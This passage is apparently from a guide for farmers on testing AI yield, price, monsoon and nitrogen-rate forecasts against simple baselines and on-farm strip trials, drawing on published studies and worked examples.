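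England's record dry July in 2026 would have been a hard test for a yield model trained only on earlier English harvests. A farmer can ask the supplier which seasons in the training data were the driest and wettest, and compare them with the current one. If the current season falls outside that range, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate this season's forecast will be.

### From one region to another, and from a county to a field

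Using a model in a new area causes similar problems. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, divided about 1,200 American counties into seven farming regions and tested two neural networks. GNN-RNN uses weather and information from neighbouring counties, and MMST-ViT combines weather with satellite images. When Chakravarty tested them on a region left out of the training data, R² was often negative.

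GNN-RNN's typical error for maize in the Heartland region in 2022 was 22.7 bushels an acre when it was trained on the Heartland's own earlier years. When it was trained on data from three other regions instead, the error was 27.8 bushels, 22% higher. The same kind of change raised the error by 48% in the Northern Great Plains. MMST-ViT lost only 5% of its accuracy in the Heartland test, but its error there was 34.9 bushels because it was less accurate to begin with. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe such a model as stable across regions even when a less stable model forecasts better in all of them.

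The Prairie Gateway region was consistently the hardest to predict. Chakravarty attributes this partly to its dry climate and to irrigation, which was missing from the models' inputs. Forecasts are likely to be less accurate for any farm that differs from its neighbours in something the model has no data on, such as drainage or irrigation.

Even a model trained in the right region usually forecasts something broader than a farm's yield, such as a county average. Better yields elsewhere in the county offset losses from hail, late drilling or blackgrass in individual fields, but that doesn't help the farmer whose field was hit. The satellite images in Chakravarty's data are also averaged over squares 9 km across, which erases differences between fields.

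Suppose a county forecast has a typical error of 0.6 t/ha, and a farm's yield typically departs from the county average by 0.8 t/ha, even after allowing for the fact that it usually does better or worse. If the two are unrelated, the squares add:

√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 t/ha

The forecast has an error of 0.6 t/ha for the county and 1.0 t/ha for the farm. Even a perfect county model would leave an error of 0.8 t/ha for the farm. The farmer can measure this remaining error only from the farm's own yield records.

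### Skill against a five-year average

An error of 1.0 t/ha might be good or bad, depending on how well the farmer could have done without the tool. Forecasters measure this as skill:

skill = 1 − (the tool's error ÷ the baseline's error)

A skill score compares a tool's forecasts with those from a simple, free baseline, such as assuming that next year's yield will equal the average of the last five years. A score of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means the tool does no better than the baseline. A negative score means it does worse, and the farmer would be better off ignoring it.

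Suppose the example farm has kept the tool's forecasts for its last five harvests, and the five harvests before those yielded 8.6, 8.9, 7.8, 9.1 and 8.6 tonnes per hectare. All figures in the table are in the same unit.

| Harvest | Actual yield | Average of previous five | Its error | Tool's forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
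| 3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Average error | | | 0.70 | | 0.42 |

The tool's skill is 1 − 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.40, so its overall error was 40% smaller than the baseline's. But it did slightly worse than the baseline in the fourth year, when the farm harvested 0.85 t/ha less than it needed to meet its costs and loan repayments. The tool was good at distinguishing decent years from very good ones, but it did not predict the bad year.

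The method of calculation can change the result a lot. Leaving out the fourth year as an outlier would raise the skill to 0.68. Using root-mean-square errors, which give the large miss more weight, would reduce it to below 0.2. Both averaging methods are valid, but a farm with little cash to spare has good reason to prefer the one that gives large misses more weight.

Five harvests are also too few to show whether the tool is better than the baseline. The tool beat the baseline in four of the five years, but a tool with only an even chance of beating it each year would do at least that well 6 times in 32, or about one time in five.

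The farm's budget assumes a yield of 8.5 t/ha, which equals the average of its latest five harvests. The farm could have budgeted that figure without a model, so a forecast has to be more accurate than the average to be worth paying for. By July the farmer has walked the fields and knows whether the crop is thin, so a July forecast should also be more accurate than the farmer's own estimate that month.

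### Price forecasts

On the example farm, a £10 error in the wheat price changes income by £85 a hectare, more than the £50 left after loan repayments. The natural baseline for a price forecast is the futures price, at which people agree now to buy or sell grain on a later date. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so futures prices tend to reflect public information about harvests, stocks and wars.

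Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, compared 17 forecasting methods on monthly American farm prices from 1997 to 2025. The five time-series foundation models they tested took the top five places for forecasts up to 12 months ahead. These models are neural networks pretrained on very large collections of data from many fields and applied to farm prices without further training. A naive forecast came sixth, ahead of every neural network trained from scratch on the price data. A few hundred monthly prices are probably too few to train such a network well.

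Wang and Zhang then forecast the average price that farmers would receive over a marketing year. They compared their forecasts with those of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which adds the usual gap between farm and futures prices to the current futures price. The test covered 2017 to 2024, excluding the Covid period.

| Crop | Best model's average error compared with USDA's |
|---|---|
| Wheat | 54.9% lower |
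| Maize | 18.5% lower |
| Soybeans | 6.9% lower |
| Cotton | USDA more accurate |

These results conflict with many earlier studies in which futures-based forecasts beat statistical ones. On wheat, 14 of the 17 methods beat USDA, including several older ones. The striking wheat figure therefore suggests both that the best model was good and that USDA's wheat forecasts were poor in those years.

The annual comparison also uses fewer than eight marketing years per crop. Choosing the best of 17 methods after seeing the results favours methods that were lucky. The best model for soybeans differed from the best for wheat and maize, and a farmer in 2017 could not have known which to pick. Most of the foundation models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their pretraining data might include prices from the test years. Excluding Covid also removes the kind of shock that can ruin a budget.

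Futures prices have a practical advantage over even a more accurate forecast, because a farmer can sell at roughly the futures price. If a model forecasts £220 a tonne for November and November futures trade at £200, the farmer can lock in only about £200 today. The example farm could reasonably budget at a merchant's forward price and treat the £220 forecast as a reason to consider leaving some grain unsold.

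### AI monsoon forecasts in India

One of the largest tests of AI forecasts for farmers took place in India, where many farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after early rain and a dry spell follows, they can lose the crop. In 2025 the Indian government sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of the probability that the monsoon rains would start locally in each of the next four weeks.

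In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) used rain-gauge records to test how well six AI weather models forecast the start of the rains, compared with a baseline of the average start date in each area. In India's main monsoon region, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the baseline's for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as good as the baseline or worse. The models were also generally overconfident, because the rains started less often than their probabilities implied.

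To get more test years, the researchers ran the models on 1965–1978, before the period that most of the training data cover. FuXi-S2S's probabilities for the next 15 days were worse than the baseline's in the three years available outside its training data, but the model did better over a period that overlapped with that data. With only three test years, this could be bad luck, but overfitting would produce the same pattern.

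Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they built and scored the forecasts that farmers received. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the rains start that week and 0.49 if they don't, so lower scores are better.

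The main improvement was a harder baseline. A historical average understates what farmers know late in the season, because they can see that the rains haven't come. In one area, the historical average gave a 9% chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June. Given that they hadn't yet started, the chance was 42%. A model could easily beat the historical average and still give farmers worse information than they already had.

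Beyond one week ahead, the AI models on their own did not meet this standard. The researchers blended two of them with the updated historical probabilities, weighting each source more heavily at lead times where it had been more accurate. They tested the blend by leaving out one year at a time from 2000 to 2024. At one week ahead, its Brier score was about 15% better than the harder baseline's and 25% better than the ordinary average's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted four weeks. In 1965–1978, it was smaller and lasted three weeks.

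The live forecasts of 2025 are better evidence because the researchers archived them publicly as they made them. The monsoon reached southern India eight days early that year, then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than the ordinary average's. Part of that margin arose because the ordinary average was less accurate than usual, while the blend was about as accurate as usual. The result also covers only one monsoon, however many farmers received the messages.

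The scoring left out some forecasts that arrived too late. In seven areas the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before any forecast went out, and in five more the only forecast came one to three days afterwards. Leaving these out is fair when judging the model, but a farmer who got the forecast late couldn't use it, however accurate the model was.

In May 2026, India's weather service launched an AI monsoon forecasting system covering 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts). According to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), the minister responsible put its error margin at around four days. That figure means little without a baseline and a lead time, because a four-day error would be impressive a month ahead but poor a week ahead.

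Early in the season, the same weather service missed on a separate forecast, for the monsoon's arrival in the southern state of Kerala. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) gives the forecast date as 26 May. Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) put the delay at about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin. The miss is weak evidence about the block forecasts, because Aitken and colleagues note that the Kerala date has little correlation with when the rains start elsewhere. Judging the block forecasts would require scoring them as in 2025, against the harder baseline.

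OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to help bring such forecasts to 100 million smallholders within three years. But a model that scores well for one purpose can do poorly for another. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) found that Google's GraphCast model had almost no average error in monsoon rainfall but consistently predicted too little heavy rain. A farmer deciding whether a field will flood needs accurate forecasts of heavy rain.

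Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, describe the opposite case, a model that predicts drizzle on dry days. Such a model can score well on overall error while leaving farmers with hardly any days that seem fit for harvesting. They also warn that AI makes it cheap to produce realistic-looking "farm-level" forecasts, even where no one has the local measurements needed to check them. Keeping rain-gauge records is therefore worthwhile before paying extra for a forecast of one farm's weather.

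### Accepting, discounting or rejecting a forecast

The checks below work for yields, prices and weather, and most need only a spreadsheet.

1. Check that the forecast covers the right thing. A county yield needs adjusting with the farm's own records, and a forecast that arrives after the farmer has spent the money can't help the budget.
2. Ask the supplier for its forecasts for at least five held-out years, made with only the information available at the same point in the season. Forecasts archived before the harvest are better than ones reconstructed later. The October 2026 checklist from Aitken and colleagues also asks developers to disclose any choices they made after looking at the test results, because such choices make a held-out year less of a test.
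3. Calculate the skill against the best free alternative, such as the five-year average yield or the futures price. For a probability, check too that events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.
4. Look at the worst year separately, and find out whether the supplier left any years out.
5. Compare this season's weather, prices and practices with the range in the training data.

A forecast can serve as the budget figure if it has beaten the baseline over several held-out years, did no worse than the baseline in the bad years, and was trained on data that covers conditions like the current season's. It still needs a range around it, and an accurate yield forecast doesn't guarantee a profitable input rate.

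It makes sense to discount a forecast from a tool that has some skill but a short record, poor results in bad years, or testing only over a wider area than the farm. A simple way is to budget on the midpoint between the baseline and the forecast. The example farm's tool falls into this group, so if it forecast 9.1 t/ha against the five-year average of 8.5, the budget would use 8.8. The midpoint is a rule of thumb, but the Indian results support the general idea, since the blend of AI forecasts and historical records did better than either alone.

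The forecast is unsuitable for budgeting if the supplier can offer only test results from a random split of the data, if its skill is zero or negative, or if the season is well outside anything in the training data. The example farm would then budget on 8.5 t/ha, or on less if the crop already looked poor.

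## Checking a recommended input rate

The most profitable nitrogen rate depends on the slope of the yield curve (the extra grain from one more kilogram of nitrogen), not on its height. A tool that forecasts yields accurately can therefore still recommend an unprofitable rate, so its rates need a separate test.

### Why a small error in the slope matters

On the example farm, the slope at a nitrogen rate of N kg/ha is 40 − 0.16N kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen. The slope equals the farm's price ratio of 5 at 219 kg/ha, the best rate.

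Suppose a model overestimates the slope of the yield curve by 8 kg of grain per kilogram of input at every rate. It will recommend 269 kg/ha, which is 50 kg/ha too much and loses £40 a hectare. But if its yield prediction is exactly right at 219 kg/ha, its predictions at 169 and 269 kg/ha will be wrong by only 0.4 t/ha. The American yield models described earlier had typical errors of 1.2 to 2.4 t/ha, so a test of yield accuracy would probably miss an error this small.

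Wang and Yang give a similar example using a measured wheat yield curve. The predicted yields were off by only 0.24 t/ha, but the predicted curve flattened too slowly as nitrogen increased. The recommended nitrogen rate was therefore 50 kg/ha too high, and following it lost 0.11 t/ha of grain.

Ordinary farm records are also a poor source for learning how much yield extra nitrogen adds, because most fields get a single nitrogen rate each year. If farmers put more nitrogen on their best fields, a model may count the effect of better soil as an effect of the fertiliser. Trials that apply several rates within the same field avoid this problem. A farmer can ask the supplier how many such trials are in the model's training data, and on what soils.

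### How prices move the best rate

The best nitrogen rate changes with the ratio of the nitrogen price to the grain price. A tonne of ammonium nitrate contains 345 kg of nitrogen, so dividing its price by 345 gives the price of a kilogram of nitrogen. Dividing that by the price of a kilogram of grain gives the ratio. AHDB's *Does it pay to cut nitrogen fertiliser?* gives an example with ammonium nitrate at £785 a tonne and wheat at £275 a tonne. Nitrogen then costs £2.28 a kilogram, the ratio is 8.3, and AHDB recommends applying 35 kg/ha less than its standard rate.

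On the example farm's curve, each one-point rise in the ratio lowers the best rate by 6.25 kg/ha. The table applies this to prices that Wang and Yang collected for 2020 to 2023. The last row uses the farm's budgeted wheat price of £200 and the price of UK-produced ammonium nitrate on 20 March 2026 from AHDB's *Nitrogen fertiliser prices significantly up since the start of the Middle East conflict* (2026).

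| Date | Ammonium nitrate, £/t | Wheat, £/t | Price ratio | Best rate on the example farm, kg/ha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 234 | 165 | 4.1 | 224 |
| July 2022 | 841 | 280 | 8.7 | 196 |
| January 2023 | 700 | 190 | 10.7 | 183 |
| May 2023 | 390 | 185 | 6.1 | 212 |
| March 2026 | 504 | 200 | 7.3 | 204 |

Fertiliser cost more in July 2022 than in January 2023, but the best application rate was higher in July because wheat was also expensive. A tool that tracks only the fertiliser price would wrongly recommend a lower rate for July.

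A rise in the nitrogen price can change the budget much more than it changes the recommended rate. At the March 2026 price of £1.46 a kilogram, the example farm would be about £101 a hectare worse off if it kept applying 219 kg/ha. Cutting the rate to 204 kg/ha would recover only about £3 of that. A tool with an out-of-date nitrogen price can therefore recommend a nearly correct rate while the budget built on it is badly wrong.

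The standard British fertiliser advice is AHDB's Nutrient Management Guide (RB209). According to AHDB's *Nitrogen fertiliser adjustment calculator for cereals and oilseeds*, RB209's cereal recommendations assume a price ratio of 5, and farmers adjust for prices separately. The calculator makes this adjustment using the fertiliser price, the grain price, the crop and the farm's usual rate. According to Defra's *Planning your fertiliser and nutrient use* (2026), it also estimates the effect on yield.

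AHDB's adjustments, roughly 11 kg/ha per point in the example above, are larger than the example farm's curve would suggest, because AHDB's curve is flatter. AHDB's *How should farmers manage costly nitrogen fertilisers?* puts the yield lost by cutting 30 kg/ha of nitrogen from the best rate at 0.19 t/ha. At a ratio of 5, the saved nitrogen is worth 0.15 t/ha of grain, so the net loss is only 0.04 t/ha, compared with 0.07 t/ha for the same cut on the example farm.

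A farmer can use these adjustments to test any nitrogen tool quickly, by entering a fertiliser price that doubles the ratio from 5 to 10 and checking whether the recommendation falls. If it doesn't change, the tool is probably aiming for the highest yield or using a stored price. For wheat, a fall of 30 to 60 kg/ha is plausible, but a much larger one needs explaining.

### Machine learning against the standard wheat advice

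Wang and Yang tested whether machine learning could improve on RB209, using 892 yield curves from two long-running English experiments. Broadbalk, at Rothamsted, supplied 402 curves from 53 harvests between 1968 and 2022. Woburn, on lighter soil, supplied 490 curves from 43 years, and the researchers used these curves only for testing.

Researchers fitted a curve through the yields at 0, 144 and 288 kg/ha of nitrogen for each part of the Broadbalk field in each year. They then trained six types of model to predict those three yields from information such as the weather, the previous crop and the age of the wheat variety. Two were simple averages of past curves. The others were ridge regression, a Gaussian process, a random forest and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

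The researchers held out one year at a time, took the most profitable rate from each predicted curve, and calculated how much profit that rate would forgo on the measured curve. They repeated this for price ratios from 3 to 12, which cover every price in the table above.

#### Accuracy did not rank the advice

The models with the most accurate yield predictions did not give the most profitable advice. Wang and Yang compared six models and found a Spearman's ρ of 0.09 between yield error and profit forgone, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a farmer choosing among these six by yield accuracy would have gained little.

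Scoring the recommended rates by their distance from the best rate would not have worked either, because the best rate was uncertain. When the researchers removed one observation and refitted a curve, the estimated best rate typically moved by about 23 kg/ha. Even a perfect model could therefore fail a test that required its advice to be within 20 kg/ha of that estimate. A supplier that reports an average error of 10 kg/ha should be able to explain how it measured the best rate so precisely.

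#### RB209 did better at normal prices

At price ratios up to 6, all six types of model had a higher median loss than the standard advice, RB209, even though they could be trained on data no farmer would have had. The researchers held out one year at a time, so the training data could include harvests from after the year being predicted. The models did better than RB209 only at ratios of about 7 and above.

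The result at high prices is weaker than it looks because Wang and Yang describe RB209 as not adjusting for prices and kept its rate at 219 kg/ha throughout. AHDB publishes tables of price adjustments alongside the standard rates, and its *Adjusting N rates and alternative fertiliser management options* describes extending those tables in March 2022 to cover ammonium nitrate at up to £863 a tonne. A farmer who used them would not have applied 219 kg/ha at a ratio of 12.

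RB209's median loss rose from 0.058 t/ha at a ratio of 5 to 0.246 t/ha at 12. On the example farm's curve, failing to cut the rate would alone lose 0.15 t/ha at a ratio of 12. Much of the increase may therefore come from leaving out the price adjustment, and the study doesn't show that machine learning beats RB209 when farmers use it as AHDB tells them to.

#### Correcting the advice after the model

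Wang and Yang then tried 12 changes to a system based on TabPFN. Five altered the model or its inputs, and none gave a reliable improvement. Adding the season's rainfall, temperature and sunshine made the losses 13% worse, even though a farmer choosing a rate in advance would not have had most of that information.

The other seven changes adjusted the model's recommendations without changing the model itself. The successful ones combined two steps. Damping moves each recommendation part of the way towards the average for similar fields, and shifting adds or subtracts a fixed amount based on earlier errors. If the recommendation was 260 kg/ha for a field whose group averaged 220, damping by half would give 240, and a shift of −10 would then give 230. The final version also limited the correction when the six models' outputs differed widely.

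This correction cut the loss by 24%, from 0.080 to 0.061 t/ha, a gain of 0.019 t/ha, or about £4 a hectare with wheat at £200 a tonne. But the correction was the best of 12 tried on the same data, and the researchers' planned statistical tests found no significant improvement (p = 0.70). They attribute the lack of significance to a few extreme years. Resampling the years instead gave a range of −0.001 to 0.057 t/ha for the gain.

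The test at Woburn is stronger evidence because the researchers applied the correction there without retraining or adjusting anything. The median loss fell by 43%, from 0.074 to 0.042 t/ha (p = 0.034). When they assigned the curves to the wrong field groups, the gain disappeared, so the groups seem to contain real information about how the fields respond.

Both percentages compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one, not with RB209. A supplier could truthfully quote the 43% while selling advice no better than RB209, which is free. On Broadbalk, the corrected model's loss was 0.061 t/ha, higher than the 0.035 t/ha that Wang and Yang report for RB209 in another comparison. They may have calculated the two figures differently, however.

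#### What machine learning could still add

The researchers prefer to start with RB209 and add a damped correction from the model. The table compares this design with the alternatives on about 340 Broadbalk curves, using medians across the price ratios. A large error is a loss of more than 0.3 t/ha, or £60 a hectare on the example farm.

| Advice | Median loss, t/ha | Average error in the rate, kg/ha | Large errors |
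|---|---|---|---|
| RB209 alone | 0.035 | 6 too high | 42 |
| Machine learning alone | 0.070 | 25 too high | 62 |
| RB209 with a damped correction | 0.033 | 1 too high | 37 |

The combined design had almost the same median loss as RB209, and Wang and Yang advise reading it as "no worse". They argue for it mainly because it makes fewer large errors. That could matter to a farm with £50 a hectare to spare, but the reduction is only five curves in about 340. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the worst tenth of RB209's losses, with 0.56 t/ha in one place and 1.7 to 3.5 t/ha in another.

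The other benefit is adjusting the rate to prices. At January 2023 prices, the best rate was about 38 kg/ha lower than at a price ratio of 5. Wang and Yang estimate that using the lower rate would have cut fertiliser spending by £82 a hectare, or £16,400 across the example farm. Profit would have changed much less because the crop would also have yielded less, but the farm would have needed a smaller operating loan. AHDB's free calculator offers much of this benefit.

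The same method can estimate the cost of cutting emissions. If farmers followed the advice for a ratio of 8 when the real ratio was 5, they would typically lose £7.90 and avoid 246 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare. That works out at £32 a tonne, so a farmer offered more than this for reducing fertiliser emissions might reasonably apply less than the most profitable rate.

The six models' recommended rates also tended to differ more where the advice was further from the best rate (ρ = 0.48). So a farmer who gets very different rates from two tools has reason to stay near the standard advice until the cause is clear.

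### What happened with maize in the American Midwest

Standard advice was also hard to beat in an earlier comparison. *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states* (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2020) tested 31 ways of choosing a nitrogen rate for maize. The 49 trials ran between 2014 and 2016, each with eight nitrogen rates. The best rate ranged from zero to 315 kg/ha, so a good tool could have helped a lot.

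Only 10 of the 31 tools recommended more nitrogen where the crop needed more, and the best of them explained 20% of the variation. Depending on the tool, 13% to 44% of recommendations were within 30 kg/ha of the best rate.

Several tools used the farmer's expected yield to calculate how much nitrogen the crop would need. Three of these tended to recommend more nitrogen for places that needed less. A soil that supports a heavy crop may also supply much of the crop's nitrogen, so a high expected yield doesn't necessarily mean extra fertiliser will pay for itself.

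A regional average of past trials, adjusted for prices, was among the better tools. It came within 30 kg/ha at about 40% of the sites where the researchers could test it, although it used no information about the individual field. Like RB209, it avoided many large mistakes but did not predict which fields were unusual.

A crop simulator called Maize-N did worst, losing an average of $269 a hectare compared with the best rate. It recommended too little nitrogen overall, and none for several fields that needed it. The other tools lost between $50 and $154 a hectare. Ransom and colleagues describe these tools' returns as similar because the differences were not statistically significant. But a gap of about $100 a hectare would matter to most farms, and 49 very different trials may have been too few to confirm it.

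The same researchers later used a relative of lasso regression to combine a yield-based formula, a soil nitrate test and Maize-N (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2023, *Combining corn N recommendation tools for an improved economical optimal nitrogen rate estimation*). The combination explained 46% of the variation in the best rate, compared with 19% for the best of the three tools alone, and did not reduce profit. Maize-N's output therefore had some value in combination, even though its own advice was poor. However, the researchers tuned the method on random splits of the 49 trials, so it still needs testing in a new season.

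In *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*, Arya, Soale and Rekabdarkolaee (2026) reanalysed these trials and found more evidence that accurate yield predictions can still lead to poor recommendations. One of their methods used the regression that fitted yields best, with an R² of 0.69. When they tested it on parts of each field left out of the analysis, its recommendations yielded 1.55 t/ha less than the best plot. Their preferred method yielded 1.17 t/ha less than the best plot and used only slightly more nitrogen than the first method.

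That preferred method first ruled out treatments that had done poorly across a state, then chose the lowest nitrogen rate that had done nearly as well as the best at each site. On the data used to develop it, the method seemed to reduce the yield shortfall to 0.85 t/ha, compared with 1.15 t/ha when one treatment was used everywhere. On the data left out of development, the improvement almost disappeared, with shortfalls of 1.17 and 1.19 t/ha.

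It did use about 65 kg/ha less nitrogen, which would save $57 a hectare at the price Ransom and colleagues used. But the single treatment was easy to beat on cost, because the researchers had chosen it for the highest average yield without counting fertiliser cost. A comparison with the price-adjusted regional average would have been more useful to a farmer.

### Language models that choose inputs in a simulator

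The tools above recommend a rate for a whole season or for one dressing. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to make a series of decisions, using the process-based crop simulators WOFOST, DSSAT and Cycles.

In the fertiliser and irrigation tasks, the model receives a written description of the crop, soil and weather every ten simulated days. It writes a short explanation and picks an action, such as applying 40 kg/ha of nitrogen or doing nothing. At harvest, the program calculates profit by subtracting the cost of the inputs from the yield, with each kilogram of nitrogen costing 3.5 kg of crop. The model plays through the same season four times, and training, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the choices from its more profitable attempts more likely.

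#### The no-action baseline

The researchers compared profits with a no-action baseline, which applies no fertiliser or water. If a policy scores below this baseline, its inputs cost more than they returned. Beating the baseline is a useful minimum, but wheat farmers aren't choosing between a tool's advice and applying nothing all season. A tool that easily beats the baseline can still be worse than standard advice.

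Gui and colleagues also wrote simple rules based on published farming guidance, but those rules earned about as much as taking no action in the weather tests. They had not calibrated the rules against experts, so beating the rules is not strong evidence either.

#### Changed weather and prices

For the weather tests, the researchers trained the model on ordinary seasons and tested it on unusually dry, wet, hot and cold ones. The table shows some of the results as profit in tonnes of crop per hectare. The neural network is conventional and chooses actions from numbers instead of text. One version learned from each batch of simulated seasons once, and the other learned from each batch eight times.

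| Test | Language model, trained | Language model, untrained | Neural network, one pass | Neural network, eight passes | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes, drought | 6.83 | 4.54 | 3.29 | 7.79 | 0.09 |
| Potatoes, cold | 7.86 | 6.07 | 5.28 | 8.37 | 0.10 |
| Chickpeas, drought | 1.85 | −0.11 | 0.54 | 2.85 | 0.01 |
| Chickpeas, cold | 0.74 | −0.51 | −0.80 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Training clearly helped the language model cope with unfamiliar weather. Its advantage over the neural network depended on how much the network could learn from each batch, since the version of the network that made eight passes over each batch did better in nine of the ten weather tests. The researchers ran that version only once per crop, so the comparison is tentative.

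Some seasons also went badly even when average results were good. In a separate test with several crops, the trained model did worse than taking no action in 17% of seasons with crops from its training data and in 33% of seasons with new crops. A farmer considering such a tool for a crop it wasn't trained on should ask how often it lost money as well as how much it earned on average.

In the price test, the model chose between maize and soybeans each year for 19 years. It was trained on moderate prices and then tested on high prices for one crop or the other. It earned about 4% more than a rule that alternated the crops, and 5% more than the neural network. The score counted only revenue, and the researchers did not vary fertiliser prices, so the test does not show whether the model would use less nitrogen if nitrogen became expensive.

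Two other results show how such a system can fail. When the researchers trained the model to act without first writing an explanation, it often learned to apply almost nothing, because inputs cost money and a badly timed one brings no return. When they trained it with full information and then hid the soil nutrient and moisture readings in a maize test, its score fell from 5.4 to 0.9, on a scale where taking no action scores 0 and following the simple rules scores 1. The untrained model scored 1.4 without the same readings. A failed soil sensor could therefore leave a farm with worse advice than an untrained model would give.

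#### Moving to another simulator

The researchers also trained the model on maize in one simulator and tested it in another. In four of the six combinations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. In the other two, both tested in DSSAT, training helped only because the untrained model never wrote its answers in the required format, so the program treated every answer as a decision to do nothing.

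The simulators differed in their available actions, measurements and weather as well as their equations for crop growth, so the cause of the failures is unclear. A real farm would also differ from the training simulator in all of these ways. Gui and colleagues did not test the models on real land, and they warn against using them to schedule inputs without local review and field trials. A larger language model might transfer better, but its supplier would still need to show this in field trials.

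### Testing a rate on the farm's own land

A strip trial compares two nitrogen rates on the same farm in the same season. Suppose a tool recommends 180 kg/ha and the standard advice is 220 kg/ha.

1. Mark out pairs of neighbouring strips with similar soil, each wide enough for the spreader and the combine. Keep them away from hedges and headlands.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which strip gets the tool's rate. If the tool's strip were always on the left, a gradual change in the soil across the field could look like an effect of the fertiliser.
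3. Treat both strips the same in every other way, and check how much fertiliser each one received.
4. Harvest the strips separately, preferably weighing the grain, and subtract the standard strip's yield from the tool strip's yield in each pair.
5. Add the value of any nitrogen saved. Here, 40 kg at a price ratio of 5 is worth 0.2 t/ha.

Comparing neighbouring strips in pairs removes much of the variation between parts of the field, because the strips in each pair have similar soil and weather. Some variation remains, so the result should be reported with a range.

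Suppose eight pairs give yield differences of −0.6, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7, 0.4, −0.5 and 0 t/ha. The average is −0.15 t/ha, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences vary, is 0.42 t/ha. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 0.15 t/ha. For eight pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.50 to 0.20 t/ha.

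With the saved nitrogen included, the tool's rate is ahead by the equivalent of 0.05 t/ha, or £10 a hectare, but the interval runs from a loss of £60 to a gain of £80. The trial suggests that a disastrous loss was unlikely in that field and season, but it cannot show which rate is better.

#### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on the standard deviation of the differences, s, and the smallest difference the farmer wants to detect, d:

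pairs = 7.84 × (s ÷ d)²

The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed.

With a standard deviation of 0.4 t/ha, detecting a difference of 0.2 t/ha takes about 31 pairs of strips, or about 45 hectares if each strip is 24 m wide and 300 m long. The example farm could do this. The difference is worth £40 a hectare, the same as a 50 kg error in the nitrogen rate.

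Detecting a difference of 0.03 t/ha would take about 1,400 pairs, covering some 2,000 hectares, or ten times the farm's area. Yet gains from better nitrogen advice are typically about this size. The correction at Woburn gained 0.032 t/ha, and machine learning alone lost 0.035 t/ha more than RB209 on Broadbalk. One farm cannot verify such a gain by comparing yields, and a neighbour's testimonial from trying the tool in a few fields is no better evidence.

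#### Testing the slope instead

A wider gap between the two rates makes a trial more likely to detect a badly chosen rate. The farmer applies 50 kg/ha more than the recommendation to one strip in each pair and 50 kg/ha less to the other. At a price ratio of 5, the additional 100 kg/ha of nitrogen has to produce 0.5 t/ha of grain to cover its cost. A yield difference clearly above 0.5 t/ha suggests that the recommended rate was too low, and one clearly below it suggests that the rate was too high.

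On the example farm's curve, a recommendation 20 kg/ha too low would raise the difference from 0.5 to 0.82 t/ha. Detecting that change takes about 12 pairs of strips if the standard deviation is again 0.4. The trial would cover about 17 hectares. It would reduce profit by roughly £700 because both strips in each pair are deliberately far from the recommended rate.

The calculation is reliable only if the yield curve has roughly the assumed shape, and it describes only the season of the trial. A wet spring can wash nitrogen out of the soil and raise the best rate, so a recommendation that was 20 kg/ha too low one year may be too high the next. Ten pairs in each of three years are therefore more informative than 30 pairs in one. The farmer should also choose the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as the tool's rate looks better makes it more likely that the result is due to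 chance.

Farms can pool trials to look for smaller gains. Fifty farms with 28 pairs each would reach 1,400 pairs, provided they all compared the tool with the same standard advice and reported every result. The average would show whether the tool paid across the group, but a farm with unusual soil would still need its own trial strips.

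## Checking crop advice from a language model

A farmer can test a nitrogen rate on a few strips before relying on it. But testing a chatbot's herbicide advice that way could kill the crop on those strips, so the farmer has to check the advice before filling the sprayer. The checks worth making depend partly on how the AI adviser produces its answers. Most AI advisers combine several programs, and each can introduce errors.

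### How an adviser is assembled

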